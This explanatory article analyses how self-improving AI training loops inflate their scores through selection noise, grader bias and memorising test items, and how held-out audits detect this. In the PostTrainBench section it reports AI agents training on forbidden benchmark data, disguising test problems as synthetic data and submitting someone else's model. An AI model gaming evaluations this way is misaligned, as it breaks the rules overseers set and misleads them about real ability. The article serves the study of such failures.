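# How self-training loops exploit their own evaluators, and how held-out and multi-anchor evaluation guards against it

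## How a self-training loop works and what its score measures

A self-training loop repeatedly scores an AI system's outputs and uses the best ones to change the system. It can change the system's weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) or the prompts, memory, tools and program code around the network. People who build such loops often describe the goal as recursive self-improvement, because an improved system may also be better at finding the next improvement. Interest has risen steeply. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, found 173 papers that used the phrase up to 17 October 2026, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September.

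A self-training loop runs without a person approving each change, so it uses a score in place of that person's judgement. The score can rise even when the ability it is meant to measure does not improve. How this happens depends on how the loop works and what goes into the score.

One round, or generation, has four steps. First, a language model usually writes one or more candidates, which are changed versions of the current system or new solutions to a problem. An evaluator then scores them, using test items (questions, programming tasks or simulated situations) and a grader that marks how each candidate handles those items. A selection rule compares the scores, and the loop promotes the winner, making it the starting point for the next generation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies the simplest rule, keep-if-better, which promotes the top candidate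 only if it outscores the current system. In the paper's experiments, the proposing model reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four failed items, then writes four rewrites of the instruction. This kind of feedback makes proposals better informed, but it also carries information about the test items into the candidates.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a self-training loop run automatically once someone has started it. The grader, or even a teacher model, may come from outside.

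### Three forms of the loop

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field by whether a system changes the model's weights or the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Weight updates are slower but consolidate gains across many tasks. Scaffold updates are quicker and easier to undo, and they are easier to inspect because code changes leave a readable record, unlike changes to millions of weights.

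*Absolute Zero* (2025) is an example of training a model's weights on self-generated data. A single model invents coding tasks, without using any human-written ones, and then tries to solve them. It has to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The system runs code to check the tasks and the answers, then trains the model as both proposer and solver.

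Some loops rewrite an agent's code while the underlying model stays frozen. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own codebase. The new agent joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, so even an agent with a low score may become a parent later. Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks in existing code repositories. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher benchmark score means better coding ability, and therefore a better ability to self-modify.

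In a more recent comparison, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) started from an agent that scored 60.0% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score to 86.7%. Their own method, which never scores a candidate on benchmark tasks during the run, raised it to 85.6%. At least in that setting, most of the gain was available without selecting on a task score. This matters because, as they warn, repeated optimisation against one fixed evaluation may produce benchmark-specific tricks.

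The third form is evolutionary search over programs, which usually produces a solution to an outside problem. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied Google's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. A language model mutates some of the better programs in a population. The evaluator, a deterministic piece of code that the user normally writes, runs each new program and returns a number. For a graph problem, this might be the number of edges minus a penalty for any forbidden triangle. In the mode they used most, the evolving programs are themselves search procedures, and each gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. A later application, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), follows the same cycle. Generated code goes through a compiler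 and an evaluator, and the top-ranked correct programs then return to the database.

### What a grader can detect

An executable test runs a candidate's code, or plays out its actions in a simulator, and checks the result, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. It checks only what its writer included, so an incorrect program can still pass. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank such tests just below formal proof checkers in reliability and above model judges, with a system's own confidence at the bottom. Even a test of physical behaviour can have flaws that a loop exploits. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop whose test for reaching a target used a spherical boundary. The agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface, and the target task never succeeded in 123 rounds of accepted improvements.

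Evaluating a self-improving agent leaves a further gap, because a test can confirm that one patch works without showing that the lesson the agent saved from writing it will help on the next task (*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, 2026).

An answer key, or list of correct answers, suits tasks with short, definite results, such as arithmetic and classification, and its grades are hard to dispute. But it checks only the final answer. If faulty reasoning reaches the right answer by luck, the response passes, and a loop that trains on passing responses also trains on the faulty reasoning. A mistake in the key does more damage than a mistake in the key to a one-off exam, because the loop grades with the same key in every generation.

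Many tasks, such as writing essays, explanations or research plans, have no answer key and no test to run, so builders often score the work with a model judge, which is a language model or learned scorer. A judge can assess qualities that no simple program can, such as clarity, but it also tends to favour long answers and answers that resemble its own. When it scores an answer without a reference to compare it with, it is assessing whether the answer looks right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics using the models' own verdicts as the training signal, in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy measured against a hidden answer key stayed at about 0.20.

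The last option is for the system to write its own tests. This takes little effort and scales well, and running the tests still catches code that crashes or contradicts itself. But if the model misreads the task, it may write the same misreading into both the program and the tests, and the tests won't catch it. SpecForge, one of the systems in the survey by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, deals with this by searching against model-written tests and then measuring the result on true tests that the search never uses.

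Weak graders are common. Of the 90 studies in that survey that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 34 rely at least partly on a model judge or the system's own judgement. In 14 studies, the system changes its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of those 14 report no fixed outside reference for checking the changes.

### What the score is made of

For a candidate c, the development score, the one that the loop uses to decide what to keep, has three parts:

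r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + ε(c)

The decomposition follows Chen and colleagues. True ability, u, is the average score the candidate would get over the full range of tasks the claim covers. The grader's systematic error, b, includes effects such as extra marks for long answers. The noise, ε, is whatever would change with another draw of test items or another run. All three must be on the same scale, such as percentage points, and the loop receives only their sum.

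Selection uses only the total score, so it favours candidates that are high in true ability, grader error or noise. Hu and Tang show that if ability and noise both follow a bell curve among a generation's candidates, the real share of the winner's lead over the average is the variance of true ability divided by the total variance. The same calculation extends to three terms that vary independently. Suppose candidates differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 1 point, in grader error with 2 points and in noise with 3. The variances are 1, 4 and 9, totalling 14. If the winner scores 7 points above its generation's average, the expected contributions to that lead are half a point from ability, 2 points from grader error and 4.5 from noise. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 test items, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%.

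So selection most increases whichever term varies most among the proposals, and that term can change during a run. A crude starting version leaves plenty of room for real improvement, so u may well vary most at first. Once the obvious improvements are in place, most of the remaining differences between candidates are likely to come from b and ε. Luck with particular items (ε) vanishes when the items change, but b comes from traits of the candidate that the grader favors, and the candidate's descendants can inherit those traits and add to them.

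This is a mechanical version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reward hacking is the case in which the gain comes from flaws in how the reward is computed. Both can happen without any intention to cheat, because a rule that keeps high-scoring results will also keep those with undeserved scores.

### Development score and audit

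Because the loop used r to make its choices, r is poor evidence of how good those choices were. An audit, meaning a measurement that played no part in the choices, gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues call for the audit to be independent in two ways. Its tasks must never have helped to select a candidate, a stopping point or a setting, and its grader must not share the systematic errors of the loop's grader. Fresh tasks address ε, but they don't reduce b if the same grader marks them.

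With coding benchmarks, it is easy to make the mistake of using the same benchmark to develop a change, decide whether to keep it and report the headline result. *CVEvolve* (2026), a system that searches for algorithms to process scientific data, adds a holdout test because a search that follows a metric can over-optimise to its development data. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) cleanly separates the final evaluation from the run. The agent saves a version of its solver in every iteration, and a separate scorer evaluates each saved version on held-out data only after the run ends. Scripts also scan the starting files for leaks, including identifiers of held-out items and suspiciously precise numbers from the answer keys.

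Of the 90 self-described recursive systems, 54 report results on tasks that were not used for any selection. That count is probably too high, since the share fell from 60% to 45% in a random sample that people coded by hand. Only 10 systems give development and audit scores for the same rounds, which readers need to see whether the two diverge.

### Four meanings of a rising score

In a constructed example, a language model rewrites a function that takes a date a customer typed into a booking form and puts it in a standard format, so that "3 March 2024" becomes 2024-03-03. The evaluator runs each rewrite on 40 fixed development strings and compares the outputs with an answer key, and the loop keeps the best version. After each generation, the model reads the strings that the current version got wrong, along with the correct dates. A separate audit uses another 200 strings from the same forms.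 The model never reads these, and scores on them never affect which version the loop keeps. The starting version gets 22 of the 40 development strings and 110 of the 200 audit strings right, or 55% of each. One more correct string adds 2.5 points to the development score and 0.5 points to the audit score.

Now suppose a new version gets 25 of the 40. It may have learned to read abbreviated months such as "Sept". That would be a real improvement, and if such strings are as common in the hidden set as in the 40, its score there should rise to roughly 125.

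Alternatively, the gain may be luck. Suppose customers who leave out the year mean this year and next year equally often. The old version assumed next year and the new one assumes this year, which is no better overall. But three of the 40 strings have no year, and in all three the customer happened to mean this year. The hidden score should stay near 110.

The new version might instead contain a lookup table with three of the failed strings and their correct dates. This is memorisation, or fitting to the test items, and the hidden score again stays at 110. In the equation, the lucky guess and the lookup table are both part of ε, which another draw of strings would not reproduce. They can be told apart by reading the code, but not from the scores alone. The difference matters because a lookup table can later grow until it covers all 40 strings.

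Fitting to the grader's errors, by contrast, can raise both the development score and the hidden score. Suppose that these customers write the day first, but whoever compiled the key for all 240 strings read "03/04/2024" as 4 March. A version that switches to reading the month first gains three strings in the development set and also improves its hidden score, even though it has become worse at reading what customers mean. Only dates from another source, such as the bookings that customers later confirmed, would reveal the mistake.

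## How selection alone inflates a score

Lucky gains like the three extra date strings inflate the score over a run because the loop keeps the candidates that had good luck and throws away the rest, so bad luck doesn't cancel them out. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, meaning that the highest of several noisy scores is, on average, too high. We can see how large the effect can get by working out what a loop would report if none of its proposals helped.

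### A loop that cannot improve

Chen and colleagues analyse such a null loop. The loop scores a starting system and then N proposals on one fixed set of tasks, applying the keep-if-better rule to each proposal. Every proposal has the same true ability as the starting system, so any difference in score is noise. They assume that the noise is independent across scores, comes from the same distribution and never produces a tie.

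Once the loop has scored i systems, each of them is equally likely to hold the highest score so far. The newest one therefore holds it with probability 1/i, and a new highest score is exactly what the loop promotes. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of promotions:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N+1)

This comes to about 2.9 false promotions for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. A false promotion brings no true improvement, but it appears in the log as a step upward. The steps come quickly at first and then thin out, so the curve looks much like that of a real search with diminishing returns.

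The size of the reported gain follows from the same picture. After N proposals, the current system is whichever of the N+1 systems scored highest. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

expected reported gain = σ × m(N+1)

where m(n) is the expected value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

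On a test of 100 pass/fail tasks, the score of a system with a true pass rate of 50% has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. With 99 useless proposals, the loop has 100 scores in all, and the highest should be about m(100) ≈ 2.51 standard deviations above the true rate. The loop should therefore report a gain of about 12.5 points, to 62.5%, even though the system still passes half of all tasks.

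The multiplier m grows slowly with the number of proposals. On the same test, 25 useless proposals would yield a gain of about 10 points, and 1,000 would yield about 16. Using four times as many tasks halves σ, which halves these gains. A loop's owner can therefore reduce the inflation more by enlarging the test than by testing fewer proposals.

Here, an audit on fresh tasks correctly shows zero gain on average, but a single audit can still be off by several points. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions of their loops on 64 unused items, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, but individual estimates were typically off by about 6 points.

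### Candidates that share their luck

Chen and colleagues present the null loop as a reference point rather than a limit on what real loops can do. Its least realistic assumption is that the candidates' scores are independent, because all the candidates are tested on the same tasks. If the test happens to contain many easy tasks, every candidate scores well. This shared luck cancels out when the loop compares two candidates, because only tasks on which their results differ can separate them.

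In the example, two unrelated systems with a 50% pass rate would get different results on about 50 of the 100 tasks. Rewrites of one prompt or program usually differ on far fewer. If any two candidates differ on 10 tasks, the noise that varies between candidates has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points instead of 5, and the expected gain from 99 useless proposals falls from 12.5 points to about 5.6. In Hu and Tang's runs, a rewritten instruction and the current one got different results on roughly 3 to 20% of items, so 10% is realistic.

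Shared luck does much less to reduce false promotions. It raises or lowers all scores together, so it doesn't change which candidate scores highest. But ties become more common as candidates become more alike, and a tie blocks a promotion. If the errors correlate perfectly, every candidate gets the same score and the loop accepts nothing.

### Three sources of false promotion

The null loop folds together two errors that have different causes, and real loops add another.

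Picking the highest-scoring candidate within a round inflates its score. If four candidates are equally good, the winner's score will on average be about 1.03 standard deviations too high, and with 16 candidates it will be about 1.77 too high. Drawing new tasks for every round doesn't prevent this, because the winner is still chosen and scored on the same tasks.

*Testing over many rounds.* A loop that tries only one candidate per round avoids the best-of-several problem, but each extra round is another chance for noise to make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose each proposal makes the system 3 points worse and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 3 points. A proposal then looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. Over 20 rounds, the loop would promote about three harmful changes. The recorded gains would total about 5 points, while true performance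 would fall by more than 9. Hu and Tang prove a general version of this result for a loop whose proposals are all equally harmful. Their proof assumes a fresh set of tasks in every generation.

*Adaptive reuse* means testing on the same items again after earlier results on them have shaped the new candidates. In the null loop, each proposal's luck is independent, but proposals that build on the current winner can keep its luck and add more. An extreme case is a "system" that consists of stored answers to 100 yes/no questions, half of them right by chance. The loop changes one answer at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. After it has tried all 100 answers, the system scores 100% on these questions, but its stored answers are useless on new ones. The best of 100 independent sets of guesses would score about 62.5% on the original questions.

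Fresh tasks in every round would stop the stored-answer loop but leave the other two sources in place. They would even increase the number of false promotions in the null loop, from four to roughly 50 in 99 rounds. The current system would take a new test each round and lose the lucky score that had protected it, so an equally good challenger would beat it about half the time.

When tasks are reused, a current system with a lucky score is harder to replace. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and it may block real improvements as well as false ones. Their evidence is suggestive. With 16 test items, promotions over a previously selected instruction overstated the true gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by a model that assumes fresh items. But in the one setting where they drew new items every generation, the final true gain was no higher than with reused items.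 Stricter promotion rules can correct for some of these errors, but they risk rejecting small, real improvements.

### How much inflation real loops show

In practice, the closest thing to a null loop is one that starts from a system with little room to improve. Hu and Tang built one by giving the small language model Qwen3.5-4B a competent instruction from one of its own earlier runs and letting it rewrite that instruction further. They used two tasks: TREC, which involves sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, and Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' queries. Only 5% of the rewrites on TREC were true improvements. Across the four planned runs per setting, the average reported gains with 16 selection items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but accuracy on 600 held-out items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 selection items, the reported gains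 were 5.4 and 3.3 points, of which 4.3 and 1.8 were real.

Selection can inflate a score even when the prompt really improves. Hu and Tang also ran GEPA, an existing optimiser that evolves a prompt by reflecting on failures. When it selected on 16 items, the reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, of which 19.2 were real. On Banking77, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

Inflation can also be tiny. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team of four AI agents trained a small base model for 104 hours. The agents chose the data and training methods and compared checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by their average score on six benchmarks. From the second day, they re-ran the evaluation for 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of the 23, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, which would be very unlikely if the first scores were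 unbiased (p = 0.003). This is the winner's curse, since a candidate usually needed a high first score to count as one of the best.

But the average excess was only 0.4 points and the largest was 1.1, during a search in which the best score rose from 16.1 to 66.9. The re-runs used the same test questions, so they reveal only run-to-run noise, not luck with the particular questions. To rule out that luck as the main cause, we can look at a separate test suite that the agents didn't know about. The final model scored 46.7 on it, up from 8.7 for the base model, so most of the improvement was real. The contrast with the 16-item loops makes sense because the Athanor search began with a lot of room for improvement and used a much more precise evaluation.

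In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to design training data for a fixed model on six benchmarks, giving 24 searches. Of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 (78.26%) ended with a lower-scoring attempt, and the other five only matched the peak. This shows that the last version is often a poor one to keep. But the 78.26% figure would be high even for a fairly good researcher, because no final attempt could have beaten the best score of its own search.

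The more encouraging headline result, that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 searches (58%), has a similar problem. If a search makes four or five equally good attempts, about the median number here, chance alone will put a later attempt ahead of the first 75 to 80% of the time. The count is therefore weak evidence that the agents learned from feedback. The size of some gains is stronger evidence. One search on a mathematics contest stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%, far more than noise could plausibly explain.

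Meng and colleagues also evaluated each selected checkpoint again on the same tasks. Across the 12 searches on science questions, contest mathematics and terminal use, the new score differed from the selection score by an average of 3.89 points. In the worst case, on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, a checkpoint chosen for a score of 64% got 52% the second time. The untrained model had scored 61%, so the checkpoint looked 3 points better than the untrained model at selection and 9 points worse on the second evaluation. Noise also raised some scores the second time, including one from 48.3% to 53.3%.

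### Noise between whole runs

The same selection effect appears when someone runs a whole loop several times and reports only the best run. The more the runs differ, the more this inflates the score. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods in which a web-browsing agent saves lessons from each task for use on later ones, and ran every experiment three times. In 17 of 24 cases, results varied more between runs than they did for an agent with no memory. A likely reason is that early luck determines which lessons the agent saves, and those lessons then affect its later tasks.

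On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 points with ReasoningBank, one of the two methods. With gaps that large, reporting the best of the three runs instead of their average would add roughly 3 to 5 points to the score. ReasoningBank's average benefit across the whole benchmark was 1.5 points, which three runs were not enough to distinguish from zero (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, which had run from easier to harder, the benefit became a loss of 4.5 points.

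Measuring the same quantity on a system that hasn't changed shows how much of a gain could be noise. Chen and colleagues recommend a null control, in which the loop runs with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used an untrained model as a control for self-training. The model was given the same 200 mathematics problems twice, with random word sampling switched off. On the second pass, it appeared to have learned to solve six problems and forgotten how to solve nine. Much of this came from servers processing many requests together. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

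Even the control needs repeating, because a single comparison can understate how often problems appear newly solved by chance. Xu and colleagues found 25 contest problems that the untrained model had failed in all 128 attempts, yet in another 128 attempts it solved seven of them at least once. Requiring two correct answers eliminated all seven, but over 110 comparisons between evaluations of the same untrained model, about 6% of previously unsolved problems still passed this stricter test.

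Some agents already make such measurements. Prime Intellect gave agents that were searching for better training recipes a slightly exaggerated estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise instead of relying on the estimate, and those runs clustered near the top of the results. Stronger agents may be more likely to measure the noise, so this doesn't prove that measuring it caused the better results.

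### Why reused benchmarks have often held up

Researchers have tuned their models against the same public benchmarks for years, and two studies from 2019 found that the resulting progress was mostly real. Adaptive reuse therefore doesn't always do as much damage as in the stored-answer example. In one of the studies, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures. According to the summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over.

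In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs et al. (2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check their rank on a public leaderboard throughout a competition, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings, Roelofs et al. found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Automated searches don't always overfit their evaluations either. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied programs that tune settings such as a model's learning rate. Overtuning occurs when a search moves to settings that score better but generalise worse. They found none in about 60% of runs, and it was usually mild in the rest, although some searches ended with settings worse than the defaults.

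Several explanations fit these results. When models make similar predictions, chance raises or lowers their scores mostly together, so choosing among them inflates scores less. People may also use a test sparingly. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that analysts who check only whether a new entry clearly beats the previous best learn very little about the test, so they have little to overfit to.

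Bertran and colleagues offer a more general explanation based on compression. Most successful strategies in machine learning are short lists of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. Suppose a short description is the only thing through which the test data can influence the final model, and that M such descriptions are possible. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between measured and true error for every one of those M models is at most

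√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of test items and errors lie between 0 and 1. The reasoning resembles that of the null loop. However cleverly the search used its feedback, its result can't be luckier than the luckiest of M models that someone could have listed before seeing the test.

They tested the idea on eight tasks, ranging from census data to language modelling. An AI agent searched for good models and saw only their validation scores. Another agent then compressed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A fresh agent had to reproduce the result using only that prompt and the training data, without the validation set. For 38 of 41 checkpoints, it came within 5% of the original. With an empty prompt, it did no better than the first step of the original search. In a second experiment, the searching agent learned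 only whether each model beat the previous best, and the final models were at least as good on held-out data.

This is good evidence that ordinary research by agents needs little detailed information from a test. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. If M includes every 32-token prompt from a 100,000-token vocabulary, the formula allows a gap of about 20 points even with 5,000 test items. The yes/no version gives a tighter guarantee because it allows fewer possible histories. For 50 attempts with at most seven improvements, it allows a gap of up to 4.7 points with 5,000 items and about 33 points with 100.

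So the reassurance applies best to loops that resemble those experiments, where the test is large, the loop sees scores rather than test items, the changes can be described in a line or two, and real improvements are large compared with the noise. Many self-training loops don't meet at least one of these conditions. The instructions in Hu and Tang's loops were short texts, but the scores were still more than 10 points too high when the selection set had only 16 items.

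Access to the validation examples can undo the protection even when an agent is capable of honest research. Bertran and colleagues stress-tested agents that could read these examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. Some tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels to make overfitting easier. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The agents had often trained directly on the validation examples, and fresh agents working from a 128-token summary could not reproduce the advantage at any of those 38 checkpoints.

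## How loops memorise a fixed test

A loop can memorise a fixed test in several ways, including by training on the validation examples, as Bertran and colleagues' agents often did. Repeating the test can average out luck that varies between runs, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a stored answer, which is correct every time. A candidate's descendants also inherit stored answers, so a loop can accumulate many of them over successive generations.

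### How test items enter a system

Test items can reach a model's weights through its training data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one GPU, with internet access, to train a small base model to score as high as possible on a target benchmark. A base model predicts text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. The rules forbade training on test data, and agents often restated this rule as they worked. A language model that audited their code and data still flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents.

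Most often, an agent downloaded the benchmark and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark GPQA, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Other agents used near-copies of benchmark problems. Claude Opus 4.6 put problems from the programming benchmark HumanEval into a supposedly synthetic dataset, adding "_custom" to the function names but leaving the logic and test cases unchanged. On BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly, it looked up which numbered samples the model it was training had failed and generated training examples to match.

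Some contamination could easily be accidental. One public dataset that Opus 4.6 used contains problems derived from HumanEval. The BFCL download has a part labelled "train" that holds the evaluation questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on it.

In all these cases, the system stores a change to its weights that makes the right answers more likely. Nobody can read the answers off the weights, and a recalled answer earns the same mark as one the model works out. Rank and colleagues gave every flagged run the untrained model's score, so their results show how often contamination happened but not how much it raised scores. The researchers suggest that more capable agents find more ways to break the rules, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second on score and had no flags.

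Runs that were not flagged may also have inflated scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, points out that agents in PostTrainBench receive the file that scores a model on the test set. An agent can therefore train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on the test, without adding any test questions to the training data.

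Loops that leave the weights frozen can store answers in code, prompts, saved skills or memory. The lookup table of dates in the booking-form example is a clear case. A system can also store facts that make an answer much easier to find. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied loops that rewrite an agent's harness, the scaffold around the model. Its main test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One task was to count the tokens in a dataset. After a failed attempt, the loop wrote the dataset's configuration and column names into the prompt, along with examples of correct and incorrect code. The next attempt passed, but the agent had much less left to work out.

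A special case can look like a general rule. Suppose a customer typed "Easter Monday" into the booking form, and the correct answer in the key is 2024-04-01. A new version of the date function might turn every "Easter Monday" into 1 April. This rule reads like ordinary code and doesn't contain the full answer, but it gives the wrong date in most years. It passes because the test has only one such string.

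Tuned constants are even harder to recognise, because every program contains numbers like them. For dates without a year, the function might assume next year for any month before May and this year for the rest. If the model tried one cut-off month after another until the function handled the visible strings correctly, the choice of May carries information about those strings. A search program's step size or time limit can be overfitted to a single problem in the same way.

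Finally, a loop with internet access can fetch a solution that somebody else has already fitted to the test. Wang and colleagues tested Agentic Harness Engineering, a method that normally includes a component that searches outside sources for harnesses tuned to the benchmark. They switched this component off so that any gain would have to come from the loop's own feedback. In PostTrainBench, after several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted a publicly available model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The submission might score well, but the score would not measure the agent's ability to train a model.

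As with the lookup table, none of this can show up in the development score, because the grader marks only a system's outputs on the visible items.

### One repaired failure at a time

A loop can also memorise a test gradually, without anyone storing an answer. In each generation, the model diagnoses a failure and makes a repair, which the loop keeps because the score goes up. Each repair may be reasonable, but the visible failures determine which repairs get made, so after many generations the system fits those items much better than others.

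We can work out how large this effect gets. Suppose a share f of both the visible and the hidden items fail, and there are n visible items. An edit repairs one visible failure for certain and has a chance q of repairing any other failure, visible or hidden. The expected gains from that edit are:

development gain = q × f + (1 − q)/n

hidden gain = q × f

The extra term, (1 − q)/n, doesn't carry over to other questions. It is there even when the edit teaches the system nothing general, and it halves when the test doubles in size.

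The date function initially got 55% of the 40 visible strings right, and 55% of the hidden ones. With q at 5%, ten edits would raise the expected development score to about 92% and the hidden score to about 73%. Only about half of the gain would carry over to the hidden strings, even though every edit fixed a genuine error. With q at 1%, the two scores would be about 83% and 59%. In practice, q probably falls during a run, because common problems are the easiest to find and fix, leaving rare ones for later.

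Wang and colleagues found edits like these when they read their loops' changes. For a task that involved compiling a large program, the loop recorded which version of a supporting tool to install, raised a time limit and noted the order of the steps. For a damaged database, it added a rule to back up the database before opening it, which is good advice for any database, and a rule to check that all 11 records were present, which is useful only for that task. They concluded that most of the edits were memorised fixes rather than general strategies. The stored details saved time on tasks that the agent could probably have solved anyway, but the hardest tasks stayed unsolved.

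These examples come from a variant that adapts a separate harness to each task, so there was little pressure for its edits to generalise. When one harness had to serve many tasks, the edits were broader, such as reminders to produce some output early and to copy fragile files before changing them. To test whether such edits help on other tasks, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. Across three models, the average success rate was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

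They read this as severe overfitting, but the original gain was small. Evolving and testing the harness on the same 89 tasks raised its single-attempt success rate by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%. Each task in the 34-task held-out set is worth 2.9 points, so that test could easily have missed a real 2.1-point gain. The evolving harness solved 79.0% of tasks at least once in five rounds, but five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%, so extra attempts are enough to explain the higher figure.

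Storing details about a task is a fault only if the system is supposed to work on other tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried their task-by-task variant on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games in which the agent has to discover the rules by playing, so adapting to the particular game is the goal. Claude Opus 4.8 scored an average of 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools during play, compared with 43.3 when it refined its play under a fixed harness.

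If single failures lead to narrow repairs, showing the model several related attempts at once should help, because a weakness that shows up twice is less likely to be specific to one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses this approach. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of agents that rewrite their own code, but most of its edits come from comparing either one agent's attempts at two tasks or two agents' attempts at the same task.

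Liu and colleagues compared the Mendel Gödel Machine with the Huxley–Gödel Machine, an earlier system that makes each edit from a single failure. Both evolved on the same 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, with the same number of evaluations and edits. The earlier system improved from 50.8% to 77.9% on those tasks, but it fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and rose only from 41.7% to 43.3% on 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual. The Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2% on the Polyglot tasks and gained 10.0 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks and 13.3 on the Multilingual ones. This fits the idea that repairs based on one failure generalise poorly, but it is far from conclusive. Those two gains amount to six and eight tasks, and a second run of either system might turn out differently.

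### Evolving on fixed or changing tasks

A loop might avoid memorising a fixed set of visible failures by replacing its tasks as it runs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, using agents that prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The checker lay outside the code that agents could change, so they could not raise their scores by exploiting a lenient grader.

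The starting agent made a single attempt at each proof. Over 15 generations, the loop rewrote the agent's workflow, prompts and tools, using 76 tasks that ranged from one-step warm-up exercises to university competition problems. One run kept the same 76 tasks throughout. In the other, the loop could retire up to six tasks per generation if every agent in that generation had solved them. It replaced them with new tasks of the same difficulty, or with harder ones once the best agent could solve 70% of the tasks at that level.

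Li and colleagues then tested agents from both runs on 244 competition problems that neither run had used. The starting agent solved 12.7%. Two agents from the fixed run solved 32.0% and 26.6%, while the best agent from the changing run solved 45.1%.

The difference between 45.1% and 32.0% is 32 problems, which is too many to attribute to luck with the test items. But the comparison was uneven, because Li and colleagues tested nine agents from the changing run and only two from the fixed one, and they picked the best of the nine by its score on the held-out problems. An agent from the changing run had already reached 38.9% at generation 2, when the loop could have replaced at most a dozen of the 76 tasks. That early lead probably came more from a lucky edit than from the changing tasks. With one run of each kind, it is hard to say how much of the final difference also came from lucky edits.

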